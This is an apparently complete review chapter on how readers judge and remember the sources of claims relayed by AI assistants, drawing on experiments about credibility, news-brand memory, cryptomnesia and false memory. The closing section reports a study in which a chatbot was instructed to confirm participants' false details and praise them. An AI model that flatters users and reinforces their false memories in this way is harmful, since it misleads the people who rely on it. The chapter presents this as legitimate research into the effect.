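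The researchers had also predicted that people would see less political bias in the egg-freezing advice when it came from AI, but participants did not. Still, on average they rated all three sources above the midpoint of the competence and benevolence scales, so they did not dismiss the chatbots.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Half of the participants read accurate but counterintuitive advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. They rated it less credible than the other half rated the more intuitive advice, by 0.20 points on the cholesterol question and 0.48 on chest pain. In the answer Tom received, a nap before driving sounds sensible, but coffee just before the nap sounds like a mistake, so he may doubt the coffee advice whatever he thinks of assistants.

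The machine heuristic may hold for some people. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to see the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest the AI nurse appealed to these participants because it seemed to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation needs separate testing.

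A German experiment in February 2024 measured perceived objectivity directly. Its 1,059 participants read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, presented as a chat with either a chatbot or a scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale). Perceived objectivity was strongly related to trust, as the machine heuristic would predict, but it was higher for the scientist than for the chatbot. The same researchers had earlier found that a disclaimer about the chatbot's data made little difference to trust. People did find the information more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, rather than all at once, for both the scientist and the chatbot.

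SciComm Bites' *Does Information Source Matter in Health Communication?* describes a study by Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025) in which people preferred medical experts' arguments for flu vaccination to an AI system's, especially when they knew the source.

The gap nearly disappears when the human source isn't a health expert. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot and found no overall difference in ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. People with a stronger belief that machines are objective gave both sources higher ratings. Whether the source was human mattered only among the strongest believers, and this result came from a post hoc analysis. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people judged news articles and social media posts about equally credible under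 human and AI labels, with a slight preference for posts by humans.

There is little sign that most people find a claim more believable simply because it comes from a machine. They may find medical claims somewhat less believable from an assistant than from a professional. But all these experiments presented the AI system as the source or author of the information, and none varied its credibility together with that of a named publisher. They indicate how credible people find an assistant, but not how readers combine that with the credibility of the Courier.

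### A trusted name on a false claim

Naming an original source can affect whether people believe a claim, even if that source never made it. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock message containing a piece of news. The news was either true or false, and the message either carried a BBC News logo, web address and link or named no source. One false message said that a natural solar cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the cooling at 0.1 to 0.2°C.

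Participants rated the accuracy of the message from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true").

| | BBC News named | No source named |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised the ratings of true and false messages alike, from an average of 1.75 to 1.95. It also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, so falsely attributing a message to a known source may discourage the questions that would reveal the false attribution.

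Vaccari and colleagues stress that people responded to false messages bearing the BBC's name much as they did to true messages. In the table, the figure for these false messages, 1.89, lies between the two figures for true messages. But true messages kept a small lead whether or not the BBC's name appeared, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the name changed that lead, so the result does not mean that the name stopped people from telling true from false. The name also explained only 1 per cent or less of the variation in each response. People answered straight after reading, and the effect of a source may differ weeks later.

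The sender was the proximate source of these messages, but the more distant BBC still had an effect. That effect didn't depend on whether participants imagined the sender as a relative, a friend or an acquaintance. This again suggests that a well-known publisher still has influence when an ordinary person forwards the message.

Vaccari and colleagues were concerned with people who deliberately attach a reputable name to a falsehood. An assistant can produce the same pairing without anyone intending it, as Tom's did when it put the Courier link after the coffee advice. If the WhatsApp results carry over, the Courier's name makes that advice slightly more believable, even if the advice is wrong.

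### Being swayed by a source without crediting it

Almost all of these experiments measured belief or credibility rather than attribution. A reader can trust a claim because of the assistant's reputation while knowing that the assistant is only passing it on. Tom may believe the 30 per cent figure because his assistant has been right about bus times and tax forms, and still say correctly that the Courier reported it.

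Conversely, a colleague who distrusts chatbots might read the same answer, ignore "according to the Courier" and complain that the assistant had made the figure up. The assistant would not have persuaded her, but she would have attributed the Courier's claim to it. An experiment that measured only credibility would record that the assistant failed to influence her and would miss her mistake about the claim's origin.

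Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss asked their students an open-ended question about who the source of the story was. About half of the students named the news outlet and just under a fifth named the friend. Others named a source mentioned in the story, or said they didn't know or couldn't remember. Those who named the friend were not necessarily wrong, because the friend was the source of the post and the students weren't asked who had written the article. Students who identified the outlet or the friend rated the story about as credible as those who identified neither. But this compares only average ratings, and doesn't show whether the outlet's reputation influenced students who couldn't name it.

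Some studies exclude participants who misidentify the source. Landrum and colleagues asked participants which source had given the advice and dropped anyone who answered wrongly. This makes sense in a study of how people judge a source they have noticed, but it means the results can't show how people judge advice when they are mistaken about who gave it.

An experiment on relayed claims would need to vary the assistant's reputation and the publisher's separately, then ask readers how much they believe the claim and who originally made it. If praising the assistant beforehand raised belief but didn't change the answers about origin, readers would be relying on the assistant as a messenger. If praise also led more readers to name the assistant as the origin, its reputation would be causing misattribution as well. Kang's results suggest that belief would change more among readers with little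 interest in the topic, but give no basis for predicting whom those readers would name as the origin.

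## What people later remember about where a claim came from

Nobody appears to have asked chatbot users, a day or two after a real conversation, which newspaper or agency an answer came from. The closest evidence comes from people who found news stories through Facebook, Twitter or a search engine. Like Tom, they used one company's service to find something another organisation had published.

### News readers a day later

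*'I Saw the News on Facebook'* (Kalogeropoulos and Newman, 2017), a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, compared what readers in Britain remembered with a record of what they had opened. The readers belonged to a panel whose members let the polling company YouGov track their browsing. When a panellist spent at least five seconds on a story from one of about twenty news websites, the tracking data showed which website it was and whether the reader had come from another page on the same site, a search engine, Facebook or Twitter.

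Between 10 and 48 hours later, the panellist saw the headline again and answered a short survey about whether they remembered the story, how they had first come across it, and which website they had read it on. In March and April 2017, 1,609 people completed 3,128 surveys, about a thousand for each route.

About 95 per cent remembered reading the story. Their memory for its source was much worse, unless they had gone to the website directly.

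| Route to the story | Named the right website | Named it when it was their main news source | Remembered the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 81% | 92% | 76% |
| Social media | 47% | 80% | 67% |
| Search engine | 37% | 72% | 57% |

All of these readers had visited the publisher's own page, but most of those who came through a search engine could not name the publisher a day or two later.

### Lost credit and misplaced credit

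Kalogeropoulos and Newman read too much into the higher figures for routes when they take them as a sign that platforms get more credit than publishers for what publishers produce. Correctly remembering that you found a story on Facebook is different from crediting Facebook with reporting it. Routes are also easier to guess than websites, because there are only a handful of common ways to reach a story online, while the study used about twenty websites.

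Whichever route they took to a story, the great majority of readers who failed to name the right website chose "I can't remember" rather than naming a wrong one. The next most common answer was the BBC, at 12 per cent for stories from social media, although the report doesn't make clear whether this is a share of the failures or of all answers. The BBC is one of the most popular news websites in Britain, so it is a natural guess for someone with only a vague memory of the page. The study is therefore good evidence that publishers lose credit for their stories, but only weak evidence that the credit goes to someone else.

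The survey could hardly have shown readers crediting the platforms with the story, because the answer options were a list of news websites, "other" and "don't know". A reader who believed Facebook had produced the story had no obvious way to say so.

Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2017), in *How Americans Encounter, Recall and Act Upon Digital News*, contacted about 2,000 American adults twice a day for a week and asked about any online news they had seen in the previous two hours. People who had followed a link answered an open-ended question about which outlet it led to. They gave a name 56 per cent of the time on average. Over the week, 10 per cent of those who followed links wrote "Facebook" at least once, almost as many as wrote "Fox News" (12 per cent).

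These people mistook the place where they found the news for its origin, much as a chatbot user would by naming ChatGPT as the origin of a newspaper's finding. But the 10 per cent is a share of people over a whole week, so the share of stories that people credited to Facebook could be much smaller. The researchers also had no browsing records to check the other names against, and some of those were presumably wrong too.

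The American results, like the British ones, show that people's ability to name a source depends on how the link reached them. People could name a source for 78 per cent of links from a news organisation's own emails or alerts, compared with 52 per cent of links from social media and 50 per cent from friends or family.

### Loyal readers and hurried readers

Direct visitors may remember the website better because it is the one they always read. Yet among people reading their main news source, 92 per cent of those who arrived directly named the right website, compared with 72 per cent of those who came from a search engine. Kalogeropoulos and Newman therefore exaggerate when they write that the differences between routes "almost disappear" in this group.

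Readers' loyalty to their main news source may account for about a third of the gap between direct visitors and search users in how often they named the right website. Readers were on their main news source in 686 of 1,098 direct visits, but in only 208 of 1,008 visits from social media and 129 of 1,022 from search engines. The published percentages imply that readers who were not on their main source named the right website about 63 per cent of the time after a direct visit, 38 per cent after social media and 32 per cent after a search. If loyal readers had been as rare among direct visitors as among search users, direct visitors would have been right about 66 per cent of the time instead of 81. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are weighted by age and gender.

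Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen (2019), in *News brand attribution in distributed environments*, analysed the same data, controlling for demographics and media habits, and found that readers were still far more likely to name the right outlet if they had gone to it directly. According to Nielsen (2018), in *Do people know where they get their news from?*, it also mattered whether the outlet was the reader's main one, how much of the article they read, and how interested they were in news. Whether the outlet was an old newspaper or had started online made no apparent difference, according to a summary for the European Journalism Observatory.

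Even with these controls, the analysis can't establish that search engines make people forget publishers. Someone who types in the Guardian's address has already decided to read it and thought of its name before seeing the story, whereas someone who searches for a topic may never have cared who published the article.

People who read more of a story were much more likely to remember which website it came from. Among those who arrived from a search engine, 45 per cent of people who said they had read the whole story named the right website, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read only the headline or a few lines. For social media, the figures were 53 and 30 per cent. Among direct visitors, 75 per cent of those who had only glanced at the story still named the right website. Tom read a few lines based on the Courier's article and never visited its website, so of the groups in the study,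 he most resembles the search users who read only a little.

Readers remembered some publishers much better than others. Among those who came through social media, 69 per cent correctly named the Guardian and 68 per cent BuzzFeed, but only 29 per cent the Sun and 27 per cent the Mirror. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute this partly to familiarity and partly to a distinctive look and tone, and note that the Guardian printed its logo on the pictures it posted to Facebook. The uniform look of a chat answer removes most of that distinctiveness.

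The two studies found opposite age patterns. In Britain, people aged 18 to 24 who reached a website through social media were almost twice as likely as those over 55 to name it correctly. In the United States, people under 30 could name a source for 47 per cent of the links they followed, compared with 61 per cent for those aged 50 or over. One reason may be that older Americans relied more on news organisations' own alerts, which make the source obvious. The American figures also count any source people named, whether or not it was correct. Neither result reliably predicts whether young chatbot users will remember sources better than older users.

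Kalogeropoulos and Newman tracked only people who clicked on a story, and only on desktop and laptop computers. They did not track people who read a headline in a Facebook feed and scrolled on, and who probably remembered less about the publisher. Unless Tom opens the link, he is more like those people, which suggests that he would do worse than the 37 per cent of search users who named the right website. But the assistant wrote "according to the Courier" in the same sentence that answered his question, and that may be harder to overlook than a publisher's name beside a search result. The 37 per cent figure therefore can't be treated as an estimate for Tom or as a firm upper limit.

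### Separating memory from guessing

Among loyal direct visitors, 92 per cent named the right website, but some of them may have forgotten where they read the story and guessed their usual website out of habit. A count of correct answers can't show how many did so. Researchers often use multinomial models to separate memory from guessing in source tests, as *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* explains.

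A multinomial processing tree shows the mental steps that could lead to each possible answer, with a probability for each branch. The probability of a path is the product of its branch probabilities, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. Researchers then look for the branch probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, used such a tree to test whether people remember if information came from an AI system or from human writers. They combined it with "Who said what?", a method from social psychology that Shelley Taylor and colleagues introduced in 1978. Participants see statements from several speakers and later match each statement to a speaker. If they confuse speakers of the same gender more often than speakers of different genders, they must have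 registered gender even when they forgot the individual. Nobody tells them beforehand that gender matters, so their errors show how they sort people spontaneously.

Metzger's version used websites instead of speakers. The researchers asked 101 German-speaking participants aged 18 to 50 to imagine looking things up online for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites. Three had AI-written content, like ChatGPT's, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia's, but the researchers didn't point out this division. The participants then saw 84 trivia statements, such as "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts", each in a simplified screenshot of a randomly assigned website.

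After an unrelated task, participants took an unannounced memory test on the 84 statements mixed with 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or chose one of the six websites.

The tree for this test contains five kinds of probability.

| Symbol | Probability that a participant… | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | recognises an old statement as old, or a new one as new | 0.79 | 0.79 |
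| c | remembers the exact website, having recognised the statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| d | remembers the kind of website, having forgotten the exact one | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| a | guesses an AI-written site, having no memory of the kind | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| b | guesses that a statement is old, having failed to recognise it | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Of every 100 statements that appeared on AI-written sites, participants recognise 79 and remember the exact website for about one. For the other 78, they don't remember even the kind of website, so they guess, assigning about 40 to AI-written sites and 38 to human-written ones. They don't recognise the remaining 21 statements. They guess that they have seen nine or ten of these before, divide those about evenly between the two kinds of site, and call the rest new.

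In symbols, the chance that a participant assigns one of these statements to any AI-written site is

P(AI-written site) = D[c + (1 − c)(d + (1 − d)a)] + (1 − D)ba

The terms in square brackets cover the statements people recognise. People may remember the exact site (c), forget it but remember its kind (d), or forget both and guess correctly (a). The last term covers statements they don't recognise but guess are old and from an AI-written site. With Metzger's estimates, the total is 0.455. The chance of choosing a human-written site is 0.43, and the chance of answering "new" is 0.115.

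Participants recognised most of the statements but were only slightly more likely to choose the right kind of website than the wrong one. Little of that advantage came from remembering the source, which added less than half a percentage point. If c and d were both zero, participants would still have chosen an AI-written site 45.1 per cent of the time.

They did a little better with human-written sites. The same calculation gives a 50 per cent chance of choosing a human-written site for a statement that came from one, against 38.5 per cent for an AI-written site. This doesn't establish that people forget AI sources more readily than human ones, because the standard errors of the two estimates of d are 0.06 and 0.05, so the true values could easily be equal. The researchers also pooled everyone's answers before fitting the tree, which ignores differences between people and can make estimates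 look more precise than they are.

### What a forced choice can show

Participants attributed 43 per cent of the statements to the wrong kind of site, but some of these answers may have been guesses rather than misattributions in the ordinary sense, because participants had no "I can't remember" option. Given that option, some might have said they had forgotten, as did most of the British news readers who failed to name the right website.

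The forced choice is useful for studying how people guess. When guessing here, people chose the two kinds of site about equally often (a = 0.51). Half the statements had come from each kind, and nothing about volleyball suggests a chatbot rather than an encyclopedia. Someone who looks up nearly everything in an assistant might guess quite differently. If a were 0.8 and memory were unchanged, people would attribute 60 per cent of the statements from human-written sites to AI-written ones, up from 38.5 per cent.

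Each of the 84 statements had a single source, the website that displayed it. No chatbot page credited a statement to a newspaper or a scientist, so the experiment tested memory for the proximate source only.

The participants also hadn't asked for the information. Tom typed a question about a drive he had ahead of him, which gives him more to remember than participants had from one screenshot in a list of 84. Of the studies that test people after they have used a real chatbot, Zindulka and colleagues' comes closest, but their participants had to tell their own ideas from the AI's, with no outside source involved.

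Metzger's tree could fit relayed claims if its two kinds of source became claims that the assistant attributed to a named publisher and claims that it made without naming anyone. Then c would measure whether people remember the publisher, and d whether they at least remember that there was one. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* calls these specific and partial source memory. Partial memory could matter a good deal in practice. If Tom forgets the Courier but remembers that the figure came from "some newspaper", he won't tell his colleague that the assistant worked it out.

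### Sources that nobody noticed

Metzger and colleagues note that participants may have ignored where the statements came from rather than forgotten it, because they remembered the exact websites almost as poorly as the kind of website. The pub quiz story gave them good reason to ignore the sources, since a quiz team needs the answer and doesn't have to say where it read it.

Another German experiment suggests how often this happens even with a single short text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), König, Podszun and colleagues gave 774 adults a text of fewer than 200 words on diets, supplements or snacks. For 383 of them, a sentence directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. After the participants had rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message about it to a friend, the researchers asked them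 whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

Only 159 of the 383 people said they had noticed the source, and 135 of those could name ChatGPT or AI. The paper's figure of 41.5 per cent for those who noticed the source includes 24 people who left the answer blank, typed nonsense, couldn't remember or, in one case, named a university. The 135 who could name the source within minutes were 35 per cent of the total. People with more education and better knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name it.

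König and colleagues suggest that some members of the online panel may not have paid much attention, although all had passed two attention checks. They also suggest that some readers may distinguish between whoever wrote a text and the sources it relies on. This matters for relayed claims because such a reader could treat "written by ChatGPT" as information about the wording and still wonder where the advice came from.

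Of the 569 people who wrote a usable WhatsApp message, only 17 mentioned AI. The paper's discussion describes this as 3 per cent of the people who had noticed the note, but the 569 include people from the group that never saw one, so the share among those who noticed must be higher unless some of the 17 were only guessing. Even so, at most 17 of the 135 people who could name the source told their friend about it. If a friend whose message didn't mention the source later can't say where the advice came from, that isn't a failure of memory.

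If readers overlook a sentence about the author of a whole text, they may well overlook "according to the Courier" in the middle of an answer. Metzger and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment in the United States with more prominent sources. If people then remember the individual websites but still confuse AI-written websites with human-written ones, inattention to the source will no longer explain the result. It will seem that people don't sort information by whether an AI or a human wrote it.

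### Facts, opinions and the sound of a source

Trivia may also be unusually hard to connect to a source. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 7,510 participants. In a typical experiment, participants saw a series of people, each with a name, a photograph, two facts ("Stockholm is the capital of Sweden") and two opinions ("Stockholm is more beautiful than Copenhagen"). After answering a few questions about themselves, participants tried to match the claims to the people. They matched opinions more accurately than facts, though they were not consistently better at recognising opinions. The matching advantage did not appear in three experiments.

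Mirny and Spiller propose that people link an opinion to its source in memory because it reveals something about the person who holds it, whereas anyone might mention a fact such as the capital of Sweden. Two experiments supported this explanation. One made facts more informative about the people who stated them, and the other made opinions less informative. The source's expertise did not change the effect.

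The British news data show the same pattern. Among readers who came through search engines or social media, 59 per cent named the right website for opinion pieces, 42 per cent for news articles and 27 per cent for "explainers" that answer a common question. However, only 92 surveys were about opinion pieces, and those pieces may have been about politics more often, a topic on which readers did better anyway. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute the low figure for explainers to many publishers writing nearly identical ones to attract search traffic.

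Tom asked the sort of question that explainers answer, and the reply was a fact about lane drifting that contained no information about the Courier. The topic doesn't help him remember the source either. Mitchell and colleagues found that people could name a source for 71 per cent of the links they followed to political news, but only 54 per cent for science and 50 per cent for health.

When people guess at a plausible source for a claim, they can also go by its wording. In *Reading the news on Twitter*, Bourne, Boland and colleagues (2020) showed CNN headlines and tweets to 42 students and 32 older adults with an average age of 71. Half of the headlines and half of the real tweets were formatted as CNN posts, and the rest as tweets. Participants later saw the plain text and said which format each item they recognised had appeared in.

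For headlines shown in CNN's format, students were right 75 per cent of the time and older adults 81 per cent. When the headlines had been shown as tweets, students' accuracy fell to 60 per cent and older adults' accuracy fell to 34 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The older adults mostly chose CNN because the wording sounded like CNN, and they made the corresponding mistake with tweets shown as CNN posts. This habit also largely explained their high accuracy when wording and format matched. After Bourne and colleagues adjusted for it, the older adults' memory for the format was clearly worse than the students'.

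People who judge where a claim came from by how it sounds may remember different sources depending on whether an assistant quoted or paraphrased it. If the assistant quotes the Courier's sentence about tired nurses word for word, the sentence still sounds like a newspaper, and these readers may later credit the press even after forgetting which paper it was. If the assistant paraphrases the sentence, it sounds like the assistant's other answers, and they would tend to credit the assistant, however clearly it had named the Courier.

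## Mistaking an assistant's additions for one's own ideas or for the original text

People can also give an assistant too little credit. Tom might think that napping was his own idea, or remember the Courier recommending coffee when the assistant did. For decades, psychologists have studied people who claim others' ideas as their own, a mistake they call unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) defines it as claiming another person's idea with no memory of having come across it.

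### The effect of working on an idea

Brown and Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of ones nobody had mentioned. According to a passage in The Marginalian (2014), 75 per cent of students plagiarised at least once in the recall task and 70 per cent did so in the final task.

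People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task also differed from Brown and Murphy's, so the computer may not be the reason for the increase.

Part of the explanation is the generation effect, which means that people recognise material better when they produced it themselves than when they only read or heard it. People also treat traces of mental effort as a sign that a memory is their own, which misleads them when they put the same kind of effort into someone else's idea.

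Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested this with groups of four students who thought of new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Immediately afterwards, the students wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined others in use, and did nothing more with the rest. They made half of the improvements for themselves and half for an older adult. A week later, they tried to recall only the ideas they had thought of themselves, and they could leave blanks.

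| What students did with the idea | Own ideas recalled (of 4) | Other people's ideas claimed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| Pictured it | 2.81 | 0.50 |
| Improved it for their own use | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| Improved it for an older adult | 2.37 | 1.35 |

Picturing an idea and improving it both helped students recall their own ideas, but only improving it reliably led them to claim other people's ideas as theirs. Perfect and Stark describe this effect as a doubling, but their averages show that students wrongly claimed ideas they had improved five times as often as ideas they had left alone. In a second experiment, on ideas for improving student life, they did so about two and a half times as often. Each experiment had fewer than 30 people, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than either figure.

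In several experiments, Perfect, Stark and their colleagues have ruled out other explanations for why people claim ideas they have only improved. Personal relevance isn't the cause, since students claimed ideas they had improved for an older adult just as often. The extra detail isn't the cause either, because students who pictured ideas that somebody else had improved did not claim more of them. Convincing students that an idea was excellent did not change how often they recalled it as their own, and neither did pairing them with an expert. In one experiment, however, improving an idea twice led to up to 13 times the usual number of false claims. The effect also persisted despite a cash incentive to avoid plagiarism and a direct question about the source, and it was larger after a longer delay.

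If the same holds for assistants, a user's own effort matters more than the suggestion's quality or the assistant's authority. Tom would be unlikely to mistake the advice about naps for his own idea if he only read it and agreed. The risk would be higher if he went on to work out that he could sleep in his car on the top floor of the car park, with an alarm set for twenty past seven, because he would later remember doing the planning.

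### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues asked participants to remember, after a week, what they had produced with a chatbot. Each participant had given five ideas, in a few keywords, for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then written a sentence about every idea. They had a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in a 2 × 2 within-subjects design, so every participant worked in all four combinations. When the chatbot was available, participants had to paste in its text and could edit only by deleting. When it wasn't, they had to type.

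In the memory test, participants saw their sentences but not the keywords. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the researchers' statistical model estimates for each combination.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 97.6 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| AI | Participant | 97.3 | 37.7 | 79.0 |
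| Participant | AI | 94.7 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| AI | AI | 87.9 | 79.3 | 89.2 |

The simple totals are lower, at 65.8 per cent for ideas and 72.8 per cent for sentences. Every estimate in the sentence column is above 72.8, so that total presumably counts a sentence as a failure if the participant didn't recognise it.

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they nearly always remembered working on it, as the generation effect predicts. But they correctly identified the source of only 37.7 per cent of these ideas, which is worse than chance. They could answer only "on my own" or "with AI support", so they claimed the other 62.3 per cent as their own.

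Zindulka and colleagues report this result as a 95 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer, which is easy to mistake for a 95 per cent fall in accuracy. The odds of something with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

When participants had both thought of an idea and written it up, the probability of a correct answer was 92.4 per cent, or odds of about 12 to 1. When they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, the probability was 37.7 per cent, or odds of about 0.6 to 1. The probability was therefore 55 percentage points lower, and the odds were 95 per cent lower. When the participant had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the probability was 28 points lower than when participants did both, and the odds were 86 per cent lower.

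Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, participants mistook about 42 per cent of the chatbot's ideas for their own and attributed about 22 per cent of their own ideas to the chatbot. For sentences, the two error rates were nearly equal, at roughly 15 per cent each. The researchers used a multinomial tree model to estimate that participants who had forgotten the source guessed "AI" 43 per cent of the time for ideas and 60 per cent for sentences. They suggest that an idea feels like one's own once its details have faded, whereas a fluent sentence sounds like a chatbot.

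The table also suggests that the origin of the wording swayed people's answers about where an idea came from almost as much as the origin of the idea itself. When neither the idea nor the sentence came from AI, participants attributed the idea to AI 7.6 per cent of the time. That figure rose by 30 percentage points when only the idea came from AI and by 28 when only the sentence did. The influence of wording is understandable, since participants had only the sentence in front of them, and 58 per cent mentioned writing style as a clue.

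This weakens one of the paper's recommendations. Zindulka and colleagues advise people to keep a task either entirely their own or entirely AI-assisted, because participants were more accurate when the idea and the sentence had the same origin. But a participant who simply assumed this would have been right in those cases without remembering anything. The tree model can't rule this out, because it uses a single guessing rate for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence.

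Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had done everything themselves, they identified the source of an idea with 92 per cent accuracy and an average confidence of 85 out of 100. When they had written up the chatbot's idea, accuracy fell to 38 per cent but confidence fell only to 80, and they were less than one point more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they also overestimated their overall scores, by a relative 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. At the average ratio for ideas, someone who was right 65 per cent of the time would have guessed about 73 per cent.

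Participants also claimed work they had never seen. They said they remembered working on about 39 per cent of new sentences about familiar problems, even though the researchers had put an invented or otherwise distinctive name in each one, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", a proposed remedy for plastic in the sea. The figure for unfamiliar problems was 18 per cent. People may therefore claim some ideas because the topic is familiar rather than because they remember working on them.

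The experiment had no human partner to compare with the chatbot, so it can't show that people plagiarise chatbots more than they plagiarise colleagues. Participants also picked which of the chatbot's suggestions to paste in. Some may have felt that choosing an idea made it partly theirs, but the questions gave them no way to say so.

The same could happen with a relayed claim. Suppose Tom writes a paragraph about naps for the hospital newsletter in his own words. Given these results, he could well believe a month later that the point was his, and then neither Hellström nor the assistant would get credit for it.

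### Looking something up and feeling that one knew it

People can also overestimate what they know without claiming any particular idea as their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things, according to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Ward's 2021 paper on the subject, states its conclusion in its title.

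The usual explanation is transactive memory, in which couples or colleagues each remember different things and rely on one another for the rest. People can then confuse a partner's knowledge with their own, and a search engine's role may be especially easy to overlook.

A conversational assistant is harder to overlook as a source than a search engine. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments on digital agents that measured cognitive self-esteem, or how highly people rate their own mental abilities. In the first, looking things up through an agent did not raise participants' cognitive self-esteem as using a search engine did. In the second, participants who used a humanised agent may even have rated themselves lower than those who used a less human one or just thought about the questions. The paper concludes that talking to an agent seems to help people distinguish what they know from what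 they have looked up.

The difference may be partly due to how much of the work the user does. Someone using a search engine chooses the words, picks a result, reads the page and extracts an answer, which leaves memories of effort similar to those left by improving an idea. Someone who asks an agent gets the answer from something that appears to be speaking, so the answer has an obvious source other than the user. If effort is the cause, people who have to piece together an agent's answer from several replies should give inflated self-ratings too.

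Another possible explanation is that people who have just talked to something fluent and knowledgeable may feel less clever by comparison. Their self-ratings would then fall whether or not they had kept track of who supplied the answer. Self-ratings therefore can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking people where each answer came from could.

Marcoccia and colleagues expect assistants to be worse than search engines in this respect, because a search can turn up conflicting sources that make people pause, while a generative model gives one decisive answer. This is an argument rather than a result, and *Mind or Machine?* provides evidence against it, at least for self-ratings. In apparent support, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes research in which people who used AI overrated how well they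 had done. But people can overrate a performance that included the AI's help while knowing that the AI helped.

The results from *Mind or Machine?* are compatible with the memory gap that Zindulka and colleagues found. A person could feel no smarter after consulting an agent and still mistake one of its ideas for their own a week later, particularly after writing about it.

### Confidence, and a study credited to the wrong universities

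Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes an experiment in which people who could consult AI became much more confident and much less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer. It credits the work to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. The description closely matches the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, including the use of questions chosen because AI would get them wrong. However, those three researchers work in Paris, Rome and Milan. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, credits French and Italian universities.

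Tom's Guide therefore seems to have misattributed a source itself. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft published a widely reported survey on AI and critical thinking in 2025, and a writer who half remembered it could easily have conflated the two, though nothing in the article confirms this.

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. They picked a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent when they could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI access. When participants were not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 per cent without AI to 9.2 per cent with it,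 so Tom's Guide is also wrong to say that accuracy merely "stagnated".

None of this measures attribution, because nobody asked participants where their answers had come from. Most would surely have known, since they had requested the AI's answer moments earlier. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people drew confidence from the AI as they might from a knowledgeable partner, but leave open whether participants were confident simply because they trusted it. When the researchers paid people for correct answers and charged them for wrong ones, participants consulted the AI less often, which suggests that they were well aware of relying on it.

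In the experiments, people submitted an AI system's answer as their own response, and they could later forget its source. The experiments would test attribution if the researchers asked the same participants a week later which answers had been the AI's.

### False details in a video or an article

People can also misremember an assistant's words as part of the original. Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists have shown since the 1970s that a question containing a false detail can change what witnesses report seeing, which they call the misinformation effect. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with a chatbot in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*.

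In one study, 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in an online survey, and others typed their answers to a "police chatbot" that just went on to the next question. A third group used a generative chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If a participant said there was a camera, this chatbot confirmed it, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. A control group skipped the questions.

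Everyone then answered questions about the video and did so again a week later. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that participants accepted.

| Questioning after the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
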